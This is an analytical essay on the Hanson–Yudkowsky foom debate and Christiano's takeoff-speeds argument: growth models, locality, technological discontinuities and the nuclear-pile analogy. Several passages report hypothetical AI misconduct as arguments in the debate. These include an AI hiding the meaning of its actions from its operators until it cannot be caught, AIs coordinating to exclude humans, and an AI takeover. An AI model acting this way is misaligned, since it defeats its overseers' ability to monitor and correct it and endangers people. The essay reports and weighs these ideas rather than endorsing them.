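Yudkowsky illustrated the loop with a deliberately simple model. In 2008 the speed of computers had been doubling about every 18 months, a trend called Moore's Law. We usually plot this against calendar time, but human researchers think at a constant speed, so the record would look the same if progress depended on their thinking time. Suppose it does, and that the researchers, along with the rest of the economy, are ems running on the latest chips.

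Let *y* be the total thinking time that the researchers have had. Chip speed grows exponentially with *y*, so in suitable units it is e<sup>*y*</sup>. Chip speed is also the rate at which the researchers get through thinking time, since they run on the chips. Putting the two together gives

d*y*/d*t* = e<sup>*y*</sup>, with the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

where *t* is calendar time and *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. As *t* approaches *C*, the quantity *C* − *t* shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and *y* rises without limit. In words, an infinite amount of research would fit in before a definite date.

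This is Solomonoff's mechanism again. If the first doubling took 18 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the doublings would add up to 36 months. The equation reaches its limit sooner, after about 26 months, because in it the researchers move to each faster chip immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling. Chip speed follows 1/(*C* − *t*), the same kind of curve as the 12-6-3 series.

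The researchers would still see their chips double in speed every 18 months by their own clocks, while the planets seemed to slow down. If they were thinking 64 times as fast as we do and got stuck on chip technology for ten years of their time, the rest of us would see a delay of about two months.

Yudkowsky used this scenario to separate two situations that people tended to confuse. Intel's engineers already used computers to design chips, but he guessed that forcing them to use ten-year-old machines would only stretch the doubling time from 18 months to about 19. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, slower chips would slow everything they did. He didn't offer the scenario as a forecast. He said that it was not remotely realistic, that physical limits would stop the curve, and that it left out the most interesting possibility, minds that were better designed and not merely faster.

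The model also assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with thought. If a chip factory still took three years to build, the researchers would spend most of those years waiting. In the model, the whole economy speeds up together, much as Hanson expected, so even someone who accepted it entirely would need another argument to conclude that one project would outpace the rest.

### Why many loops can still give ordinary growth

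Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because it was so easy to produce. A model of two things that help each other grow, with everything else left out, can give a curve that rises toward infinity. Real economies, he said, usually have dozens of factors developing together, with several feedback loops among them. More people produce more inventions, which can feed more people. Cheaper transport lets firms specialise, and some specialise in better transport. Yet growth is usually exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

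This can happen because some factors speed growth up while others slow it down. In Yudkowsky's model, researchers who think twice as fast finish the next doubling in half the time. But if each doubling is also twice as hard as the last, because people find the easy improvements first, the two effects cancel. Every doubling then takes equally long, and growth is only exponential.

Yudkowsky would say that such an exact balance is the keyhole again, and ask why anyone should expect it. Hanson could answer that something close to it has held for most of economic history. But human brains didn't change during that history, and Yudkowsky's argument was that changing them would make the difference. He also thought human economies have sources of diminishing returns, such as bad incentives and bureaucracy, that a single mind wouldn't have.

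They tried to settle what made this loop special and didn't get far. Hanson said his transport example was also a new feedback loop. Yudkowsky suggested testing a system by giving it much better or worse versions of its own output and seeing whether its progress changed tremendously or only slightly. Hanson asked where to draw the line between the two. His question was fair, because a loop can have any strength, and in 2008 nobody could measure how strong the loop would be for an AI that did AI research.

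Hanson also compared foom to the "hockey-stick" sales forecasts of internet start-ups, which stay flat for a while and then shoot upwards. A founder could show that half of all plausible models of demand led to billions in profit, but investors would still remember how few companies had earned that much. Yudkowsky pointed out that some had. Hanson agreed that explosive growth sometimes happens, and claimed only that being able to model it tells us little about whether it will happen.

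### Architecture, content and twenty insights

By the end of the exchange, Hanson thought the growth equations were a side issue. "But the real sticking point seems to be locality," he wrote in *Wrapping Up* on 7 December, meaning whether one project could get far ahead. That depended on what makes an AI system good.

Hanson divided a system into its architecture, meaning its few most important design features, and its content, meaning its many small, separable parts. If most of an AI's ability comes from content, developers will do best by adopting common standards and trading or copying one another's parts. The whole AI industry might then grow very quickly, but one project would struggle to get far ahead of the others. If most of an AI's ability comes from architecture, a project that finds the right design might need very little from anyone else.

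Yudkowsky had suggested that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but the lesson Lenat drew from it was awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. Lenat concluded that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, so he began Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's view plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and nearly everything in it was "fake knowledge", English words attached to nothing. He said that a chimpanzee's brain was vastly more sophisticated than Cyc, and that even a chimpanzee couldn't learn what the capital of France was.

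They also disagreed about whether AIs could share content at all. Yudkowsky pointed out that in 2008 nobody writing a new AI program bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it. He argued that if two AIs each form their own concept of an apple, they are in effect thinking in different languages, even if they started with identical code. Sharing would be even harder between different architectures, so improvements would stay with the project that made them. Hanson answered that most new technologies go through a phase like this. Early cars included steam-powered ones, and designs converged later. He thought researchers neglected sharing because they wanted to publish papers, and that companies with customers would work much harder at it.

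Hanson then imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness and provides just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they multiply the system's ability by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Hanson thought this "nowhere near enough" for a takeover. He said anyone who expected foom had to believe in many more such insights, or much more powerful ones, but in AI research he saw only a few architectural ideas that people kept rearranging.

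He didn't say what to compare the million with. One crude method is to compare numbers of people. If the project starts with the abilities of ten people, the twenty insights give it the abilities of ten million, but the world then had nearly seven billion people. To match the world, the project would have to multiply its abilities by almost 700 million, which takes thirty doublings. But if each insight tripled its abilities, twenty would be more than enough, because they would multiply them by about 3.5 billion. A fairly small change in how powerful the insights are therefore reverses the conclusion.

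Yudkowsky would have objected to measuring intelligence by number of people. He said that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years. A better-designed mind might do things that no number of ordinary people could, in which case a much smaller factor would be enough. But the calculation also assumes that the insights stay inside the project. If rivals learned each one before the project found the next, the whole field would improve a millionfold and the leader would never be more than one doubling ahead.

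Hanson concluded that the dispute came down to how powerful architecture is in AI, how many architectural insights someone can find, and how quickly. Yudkowsky had been asking himself much the same thing, but the next day he guessed that Hanson treated minds as black boxes and never considered what would happen if someone improved what was inside.

### A foom that takes two years

A few days later, in *What I Think If Not Why*, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. He cared whether the leading AI would improve efficiently enough, without outside help, for the gains to stay local, and whether it would build up a decisive advantage over its nearest competitor.

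Hanson replied in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. One reader observed that the longer a foom lasts, the more likely it is that a second AI elsewhere is going through one too. But another thought that an AI on an accelerating curve would look unimpressive for most of the two years, so nobody would see a reason to act until it was too late.

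The 12-6-3 series lends some support to the second reader, since the leading project's output has only quadrupled three quarters of the way through. A government would need to notice that output was accelerating, because its level would not yet look alarming. But assuming that the project stays secret for two years is a much larger assumption than assuming it does for a weekend, and Hanson questioned secrecy, among other things, in his argument about leaks.

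Hanson expected growth that would transform the world within a few years, and Yudkowsky could accept a foom of about the same length, so they did not disagree about how long takeoff would last in calendar time.

### Whether AIs that keep pace with one another would push people aside

Hanson had also asked whether Yudkowsky worried more about how the winning project would treat the losers or about its AI turning on its makers. Yudkowsky immediately answered that the AI worried him more. Locality increased that fear, because nobody could restrain a single AI far ahead of everyone else, but he didn't think people would be safe without locality.

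Commenting on *Wrapping Up*, Yudkowsky said it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't outrun one another than that AIs as a group wouldn't outrun humans. A few days earlier, he had explained that sufficiently advanced AIs might be able to trade improvements, but nobody could install them in a human brain. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology.

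Economists' standard reply to this kind of worry is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade and offer something in return. Yudkowsky answered that trade takes effort, because someone has to train the weaker party, supervise them and check their work. If thought runs at computer speed, that effort can outweigh anything a person has to offer. AIs that placed no value on people could then agree among themselves to exclude them, which he called a "trivial coordination problem".

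Hanson said that most economists would disagree. Humans evolved to cooperate in small groups, but institutions such as property rights let very large numbers of strangers cooperate, and AIs would need institutions too. If AIs exterminated humans, they would endanger the institutions that kept the peace among themselves. He expected ems to leave people alone for the same reason. He also questioned the assumption that an AI would be thoroughly selfish unless someone designed it to be friendly. Developers would want products that cooperated, and the law could require developers to show that they could pay for any harm, perhaps through insurance, as it might require of pit bull owners. Insurers who feared large claims would then insist on testing and, where necessary, slower development.

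Hanson's reply works only if the same rules protect humans and AIs, and if the AIs can't stop protecting humans without making their own protections less secure. History has examples of both outcomes. Workers don't generally seize the savings of retired people, even though they would profit from it. But European settlers in the Americas took land from its inhabitants on an enormous scale while keeping property rights fairly secure among themselves. Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because the AIs would have to agree on whom to exclude, and the weaker ones would have to trust that they weren't next. That may not be trivial, though a line between humans and machines would be easy to draw.

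Hanson and Yudkowsky would not have resolved this by agreeing about locality, because both were already assuming, for the sake of argument, that no AI got far ahead of the others.

### Hanson's case since 2008

Hanson has since restated his position many times, mostly by making the point about content in new ways. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. On one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organised themselves on it. Someone who discovered a deep mathematical theory of cities could in principle build a far better New York, use the profits to improve the theory and eventually take over the world. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this, because cities work well by getting a great many details right. He thought minds were similar, with parts too interdependent for anyone to redesign them all at once.

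Hanson and Yudkowsky debated locality explicitly at Jane Street Capital in 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Afterwards Hanson wrote that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general were, as opposed to insights into particular topics. He had reached nearly the same conclusion in *Wrapping Up*.

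Two years later, in *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson returned to the history of growth. He granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be new. But he argued that many dozens of new factors had come and gone over the past few million years, and growth had made only three large and lasting jumps. One more new factor was therefore unlikely to cause another jump, unless there was some special reason to think it would. Each jump had also spread its gains more equally than the one before, and the jumps seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He called this evidence useful but weak.

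It is certainly weak, since three cases can't establish much of a trend. Yudkowsky also used different precedents, the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans, which give less reason to expect that the gains would be widely shared. And Hanson was now describing his opponent's scenario as a small machine in a basement that takes over the world in about a weekend. Even if that is implausible, a large project might still be able to do it in two years.

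LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an index of the whole exchange, also covers material written after the book, including *I Still Don't Get Foom*, Hanson's 2014 response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Hanson accepted there that machines would eventually be better than people at almost every mental task. But he found it hard to believe that a single machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go from weaker than a person to stronger than the world within weeks. He complained that Bostrom had carefully analysed the consequences of such an explosion but had hardly argued that it would happen. The index also lists a 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

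By then Hanson was paying more attention to AI not based on brain emulation. In a research proposal to Open Philanthropy, he offered to spend three years analysing a world with many competing AIs, built by steadily accumulating software tools rather than through a breakthrough in the design of minds.

Hanson gives his most direct answer to the argument from chimpanzees in notes on his views from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He reads the research on what makes humans unique as showing that language and the ability to build on one another's culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. He thinks intelligence consists mostly of having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is mainly evidence of what a species can do once its members start sharing what they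 learn, and it tells us little about how far one mind could get by redesigning itself.

In 2024 Hanson defended his position again, this time against Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and whose views are close to Yudkowsky's. Shapira put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, and Hanson put it below 1%.

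## 2018: Christiano's argument that weaker AI would transform the world first

Hanson defended gradual progress with a detailed account of minds built from many small parts. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defended it much more simply, by observing that people can usually build a rough version of something before they can build a good one. He told a commenter that he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the case.

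Yudkowsky's written objections of September 2021 are blunt and often repetitive, but they dispute different steps of Christiano's argument, and some weaken it more than others.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output, the total value of what the world produces, completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expected it to double in eight years before it doubled in two. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3% a year, which Christiano used as the normal rate, doubling takes more than 23 years.

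The two intervals must not overlap, or nearly every takeoff would count as slow. If output doubled during 2040 alone, it would also have at least doubled over the four years ending in December 2040, unless it had shrunk over the previous three years.

Christiano thought that very powerful AI might push economic growth to something like 50% a year, and that incredibly powerful AI would probably follow some years later. In the fast takeoff he described, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Christiano pictured people working on alignment in a world already in upheaval, while he thought his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He still expected the whole process to take only a few years and warned that people could easily fail to cope unless they prepared in advance. Davidson's later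 model has a similar timescale, with the step from 20% to full automation taking about three years (*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*).

In written comments in his conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky rejected this account of his side. He expected growth of about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with growth never reaching 3,000%. He was willing to use the four-year test if an AI's consumption of the solar system counted as a doubling of output, and he was very confident that no four-year doubling would come first.

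Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means AI has a large impact sooner. Suppose that on the fast view superintelligence arrives in 2035 with little warning, and on the slow view AI starts transforming the economy in 2036 and becomes superintelligent in 2040. On the slow view, the impact starts four years before superintelligence, but it still comes a year later than on the fast view. Christiano was measuring back from superintelligence, and Yudkowsky replied that its date isn't a fixed point, because it depends on which view is right.

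World output can also be a poor measure of how much AI has changed the world. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. If people keep buying the same mix, their money now buys 82% more. If AI instead makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, their money buys just under 100% more, because the other half still costs the same. The second AI is far more impressive, but output measured this way is only slightly higher. The world could therefore be in upheaval for years without output doubling in a four-year period.

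### The argument in steps

Christiano's core argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Precursor:** before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone builds a slightly worse one.
2. **Usefulness:** the slightly worse AI is almost as useful, and would bring almost as much growth and military power.
3. **Deployment:** people pay for the slightly worse AI and put it to work.
4. **Conclusion:** AI therefore transforms the world before an incredibly intelligent AI exists.

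Christiano thought this kind of reasoning had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But the conclusion follows only if the slightly worse AI comes years earlier. If it came only a day earlier, all three premises could be roughly true of it and the world would still have no time to change.

### Most of the technology and little of the impact

Yudkowsky's main objection was that an earlier AI with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one wouldn't necessarily be 95% as intelligent, or have 95% or even 10% of its effect on the world. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, added little to the standard AI techniques it used, yet he thought it broke the trend in how well computers played. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was worth 10% as much as Amazon. He also pointed out that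 the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their famous aeroplane weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

The objection shows that "slightly worse" is ambiguous. If it means that the earlier AI shares most of the later one's technology, the precursor premise is safe but the usefulness premise is doubtful. If it means that the earlier AI performs almost as well, the usefulness premise is fairly plausible, but the precursor premise could fail because somebody might go straight from a much worse system to a much better one. Christiano therefore needs a reason to think that small changes in design usually produce small changes in performance.

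The Amazon example is weaker than it looks because it compares single companies in a market where the leader takes most of the business, which makes it evidence about locality. Christiano's premise is about what all AI systems together do for the world, and internet shopping as a whole could grow steadily however its profits were divided. Yudkowsky conceded something close to this later in his comments, when he wrote that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their most important technology.

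He had a separate argument about thresholds in the AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from the people who run it won't do something they would forbid, because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that can hide everything goes ahead, so a small improvement in ability completely changes the behaviour. The people in charge may also keep quiet about a system until it is powerful enough to be worth the unwelcome attention it would attract. In both cases a precursor exists, but outsiders see little of what it can do. The first case assumes that the AI already has goals its makers would object to, so it will persuade only people who expect alignment to fail.

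### Chimpanzees and what evolution selected for

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the chimpanzee comparison Yudkowsky had used in 2008. If the precursor of a very capable AI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and the premise that weaker AI will be useful is false.

Christiano answered that evolution favours whatever helps an individual have more surviving offspring now, not whatever leads to science or technology. Passing on knowledge greatly helps a group over many generations but helps the individual very little, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at building up knowledge could go unused. When conditions changed and evolution began to favour such abilities, they could improve very fast. AI developers, by contrast, try to make useful systems at every stage. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would therefore be nothing like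 a chimpanzee, and he thought it would almost certainly give someone a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in 2018.

Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for doesn't matter much here. Natural selection made humans by adding fairly few genes to something like a chimpanzee, and brains that had evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear plants. He concluded that there must be small design changes that give a system ability in many fields at once, and that AI researchers might find one before shallower systems had time to transform the economy. He granted that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it.

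Christiano also argued from probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that his story about evolution is true and explains the human leap. Then the leap had at least a 50% chance of happening even if intelligence is not abrupt, so seeing it can at most double the odds that intelligence is abrupt. If the story has only a 5% chance, seeing the leap could multiply those odds by up to 20. Yudkowsky thought that theories which explain away the few awkward facts we have often don't deserve a high probability in advance, but neither he nor Christiano gave a number.

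In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo examined Christiano's answer more closely and found it plausible but far from convincing. He split it into two claims. He gave a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture. He gave 30% to the second, that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. A reader calculated that the argument has only about a 15% chance of being right if it needs both claims. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the argument covers a small part of what matters and each further subdivision made him less sure that he was still discussing the right question.

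On the first claim, Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. Evolution may not have selected for it directly (45%), it may be of little use to a species whose memory, reasoning and social skills are below the human level (40%), or it may be too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). Christiano's argument fits the first explanation best. Some arithmetic supports the second. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, the chain is about twenty learners long, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long a skill survives. But as one commenter noted, some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually.

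On the second claim, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks after *Perceptrons*, a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, so people can overlook a powerful idea too. If computers become much faster in the meantime, the idea may have a far larger effect when somebody finally uses it. Developers also leave the details of a modern AI system to a training process, which adjusts the system until it does well on a measure that may be only loosely related to what they want.

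Rohin Shah objected that evolution "wasn't trying", which is different from being bad at the task. He compared evolution to a physics student who suddenly needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly. The student's ability in algebra jumps, but that doesn't make the earlier years of physics a mistake. Shah expected continuous progress even if people were as clumsy as evolution, as long as they kept choosing AI systems for their usefulness.

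Ngo's thought experiment shows their disagreement most clearly. He imagined someone breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they built one. Shah thought the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be similar. AI development resembles this breeding in that the field as a whole keeps the methods that produce useful systems and drops the rest. A single training run, however, may aim at something other than usefulness, such as predicting the next word, and abilities can appear abruptly within it. Christiano made this distinction in his essay, and it answers part of Ngo's point about training, but not his point about ideas that the whole field overlooks.

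Hanson thinks the human leap came mainly from sharing knowledge. Pope observes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies. AI developers already keep and build on what they learned from earlier systems, so if Hanson is right, AI has no equivalent leap to make.

### How often technologies jump

Takeoff could also be fast if AI is missing one key insight that would turn mediocre systems into extraordinary ones. There would then be no slightly worse version of the extraordinary systems, contrary to the precursor premise. Christiano answered that technologies don't usually work this way and that AI so far had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked for historical examples. Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, the transformer (the design behind modern language models),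 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which shocked specialists even after its predecessor had surprised them. He thought AlphaFold 2 combined many ideas that already existed separately, and that the real secret was how to put them together, which only DeepMind knew.

Examples alone don't show how common jumps are. The most thorough attempt to find out is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020). The researchers looked for technologies that seemed to have advanced abruptly, found historical data on some measure of each, and extrapolated the earlier trend. In their worked example, a technology has been gaining two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new invention reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the invention is a discontinuity of 95 years.

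They studied 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, which came from 63 separate events. Many of these trends were too ragged for the jump to mean much. Ten events produced a jump of over a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Six of them were:

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
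| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 |

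Of the trends, 32% contained at least one jump this large and clear. The researchers had deliberately picked trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat the figure as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate tally, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the rate 8%. The size of a jump also depends on which curve is chosen to represent the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that reflects this it was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

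The cases support Yudkowsky on one important point, which is that steady progress in a technology can produce a sudden jump in results, as he said could happen with AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the 1919 flight by a threshold in range. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about the speed ocean liners had reached by 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. It couldn't, so aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossings. When their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed, they crossed at about four times the speed of a liner. Someone watching both speed and range could have seen the jump coming, though.

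But most of these measures are narrow, and the jumps often had little economic effect at first. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, worked for about a month and then failed. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and apparently never filled its holds. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, though the evidence on that is weak. This helps Christiano's argument, because his prediction is about world output. It's less comforting about military power, because a country can gain an enormous advantage from a jump in a measure that hardly affects the economy.

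The study also found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It found none in image recognition either when AlexNet, the system that started the boom in neural networks, appeared in 2012, though the earlier trend there covered only two years. In a companion page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts said it knew of no convincing reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.

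Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had treated smooth progress as the default, so he only had to show that each argument against it *might* fail. Yudkowsky imagined an opposite essay that assumed fast takeoff and did the same to every argument for a slow one. This is a fair criticism of the essay. Counting past jumps in technological progress is the obvious way to choose between the two defaults, and it favours Christiano's, provided that AI is like the technologies AI Impacts studied.

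### A threshold of generality

Christiano accepted that an AI might be of limited use until it reaches universality, the ability to learn almost anything given enough time, and of unlimited use afterwards. But he argued that if universality is so valuable, developers will give up speed and spend more to get it early. The first universal AI would then be slow and weak, with plenty of room for gradual improvement.

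Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first general AI would be cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. But when a crude general system produces an exciting result, its makers might give it a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason why it should then take five years to become dangerous. Christiano's argument requires AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build a much better AI during those years, which Yudkowsky thought was an oddly specific thing to expect.

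It is less odd if generality comes in degrees. An AI that can do most office work but is poor at scientific research would fit the description. Yudkowsky himself called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, general in a "weirdly shallow" way, and he couldn't rule out that some shallow system would have huge effects.

### Permission to change the world

Companies often take years to adopt new software, while a very capable AI might install itself and start work in days. Christiano argued that AI of intermediate ability would take an intermediate time to deploy, so the change from one to the other need not be sudden.

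Yudkowsky's best objection to the deployment premise was that legal restrictions are the main limit on economic growth. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay comes from regulators, so an AI that designs one in an hour would make vaccines available hardly any sooner. Rich countries could raise output enormously by building more houses and admitting more immigrants, but the law prevents it, and he expected the law to prevent AI systems from building houses too. An AI taking over the world would ignore such restrictions, so growth could stay on trend until the takeover.

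He also expected the dangerous system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that developers would build AGI on purpose, but disagreed about whether the world would already be using AI that was nearly as capable.

This objection weakens Christiano's definition more than his picture of AI development. Regulation might well keep output from doubling in four years. But a company needs no permit to let AI write its software, and little stops it from using AI to do AI research, so weaker AI could speed up the arrival of stronger AI even while houses and medicines took as long as ever to produce. Progress would then be gradual inside the laboratories, while everyone else would experience an abrupt change.

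### The nuclear pile

Christiano applied the same argument to recursive self-improvement. He argued that there would be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there was AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work like that, and compared a nuclear pile whose multiplication factor is 0.999 with one whose factor is 1.001. A pile is a simple reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If there are *N* neutrons to begin with and the factor is *k*, then after *n* generations there are

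*N* × *k*<sup>*n*</sup>

After 10,000 generations a factor of 0.999 leaves about 0.00005 of the original number, so the reaction has died out. A factor of 1.001 gives about 22,000 times the original number. Raising the factor by a fifth of one per cent therefore makes the final number nearly 500 million times larger.

So a small change in an AI's ability to improve AI can eventually make an enormous difference, and Yudkowsky is right that "mediocre" and "great" may be close together in design. This counts against the usefulness premise if the AI has to sustain its own progress. But the formula doesn't specify how long a generation lasts. With a factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That is less than 12 minutes if a generation lasts one second, nearly two years if it lasts a day, and about 173 years if it lasts three months, like some current training runs.

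The speed of takeoff also depends on how quickly the factor rises and how long each generation takes. If developers raise the factor by 0.1 a year, it goes from 0.999 to 1.001 in about a week, but growth after that can still be slow. If each generation takes three months, there are only four in the following year, with factors of roughly 1.025, 1.05, 1.075 and 1.1, and together they raise output by 27%. With a new generation every day, the same rise in the factor would multiply output by about 50 million. We can't learn from the analogy which of these AI resembles, because that depends on how long AI systems take to produce better ones.

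The pile differs from AI research in another way, because people keep contributing improvements of their own. The nuclear equivalent is an outside source that keeps adding neutrons. If the factor is below 1, each added neutron leads to a chain that dies out, and the total number of neutrons in the chain, counting the first, is

1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

That comes to 2 when the factor is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If AI research worked like this, an AI that couldn't sustain any progress alone might make human researchers ten or a hundred times as productive. People would notice this well before the threshold, as long as the factor didn't skip the values just below 1. This is much closer to the world Christiano described.

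Yudkowsky also gave an example that does involve time. Over the last 10,000 years, he wrote, people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being just about able to build AI. That is an instant in evolutionary time, and he thought the corresponding gap for AI might be a month or an hour. He got these figures by assuming AI would outpace human progress by about as much as human progress outpaced evolution, which is close to what he was trying to prove.

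### Half the money, six months earlier

Training an AI system usually takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first very capable AI will therefore have enough computers to run many copies at once, which looks like a sudden jump in the amount of intelligence in the world. AI Impacts replied that most software can also be copied widely once it is developed. A new audio player, for example, can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces a slightly worse one already on them.

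Christiano made the same point about investors. If someone can raise a sum *X* to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise *X*/2 and train an AI that could only transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits for those six months. A rival could also have spent less to gain a large military advantage sooner, then used it to seize the later project.

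This part of the essay best explains why the precursor should come *well* before the very capable AI, but it covers only six months. To go back four years, we have to apply the same reasoning eight times, which reduces the budget to *X*/256. An AI that cost so much less might not transform anything, so the argument works only if usefulness falls more slowly than spending.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution produced *Homo erectus* before it produced humans, and that *Homo erectus* was only slightly worse but never went to the Moon. He accepted that a company might sell a superhuman translator very profitably for six months, but he thought everyone would still die afterwards. He also pointed out that the investors and generals in Christiano's argument have to be able to make their AI work for them. If nobody knows how to align a system powerful enough to win a war, a sensible owner of a weaker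 version won't run it at full strength, and the owner's rivals will see only a fraction of what it could do. In that case, the usefulness of weaker AI, and therefore the speed of takeoff as Christiano defines it, depends partly on how hard alignment is.

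## 2021: Christiano and Yudkowsky search for a prediction they disagree on

Yudkowsky and Christiano started arguing about takeoff on 14 September 2021, after nine days of MIRI-hosted conversations on a different subject.

### A series that began with alignment

Rob Bensinger, who edited the logs, notes in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that they start with the difficulty of alignment. Yudkowsky introduced himself on 5 September by saying he thought alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult", and he and Ngo argued about that for a week. Takeoff came up because Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay.

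MIRI's index of the series has fourteen entries. Judging by their summaries, six are mainly about takeoff, six about alignment or how advanced AI would think, and two about timelines, meaning how soon advanced AI will arrive. The count is rough because most of the conversations cover several topics. The two entries on timelines are written pieces. In one, Yudkowsky attacks Cotra's method of estimating the arrival date by comparing computers with brains, and in the other, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replies. The final log, MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), is again about alignment, and an open question session followed it.

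According to MIRI's summary of the first takeoff session, Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3 were already essentially the technology needed for AGI and only needed to be scaled up. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that whoever found out would probably take everyone by surprise. They therefore disagreed about whether the technology for AGI already existed, as well as about how fast AI would improve.

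### The crossover argument

Christiano opened by saying he thought Yudkowsky's views, so far as they predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right, and he offered to bet on what would happen by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that, on a scale from Hanson's views to his own, events had gone further toward his end than even he had expected.

They tried to make this concrete with Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly and at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought the first version was almost useless and would improve fairly smoothly with each year of research. In his view, a technology has an abrupt effect only if nobody builds it until the first version would already be very important, and people usually build it somewhat earlier.

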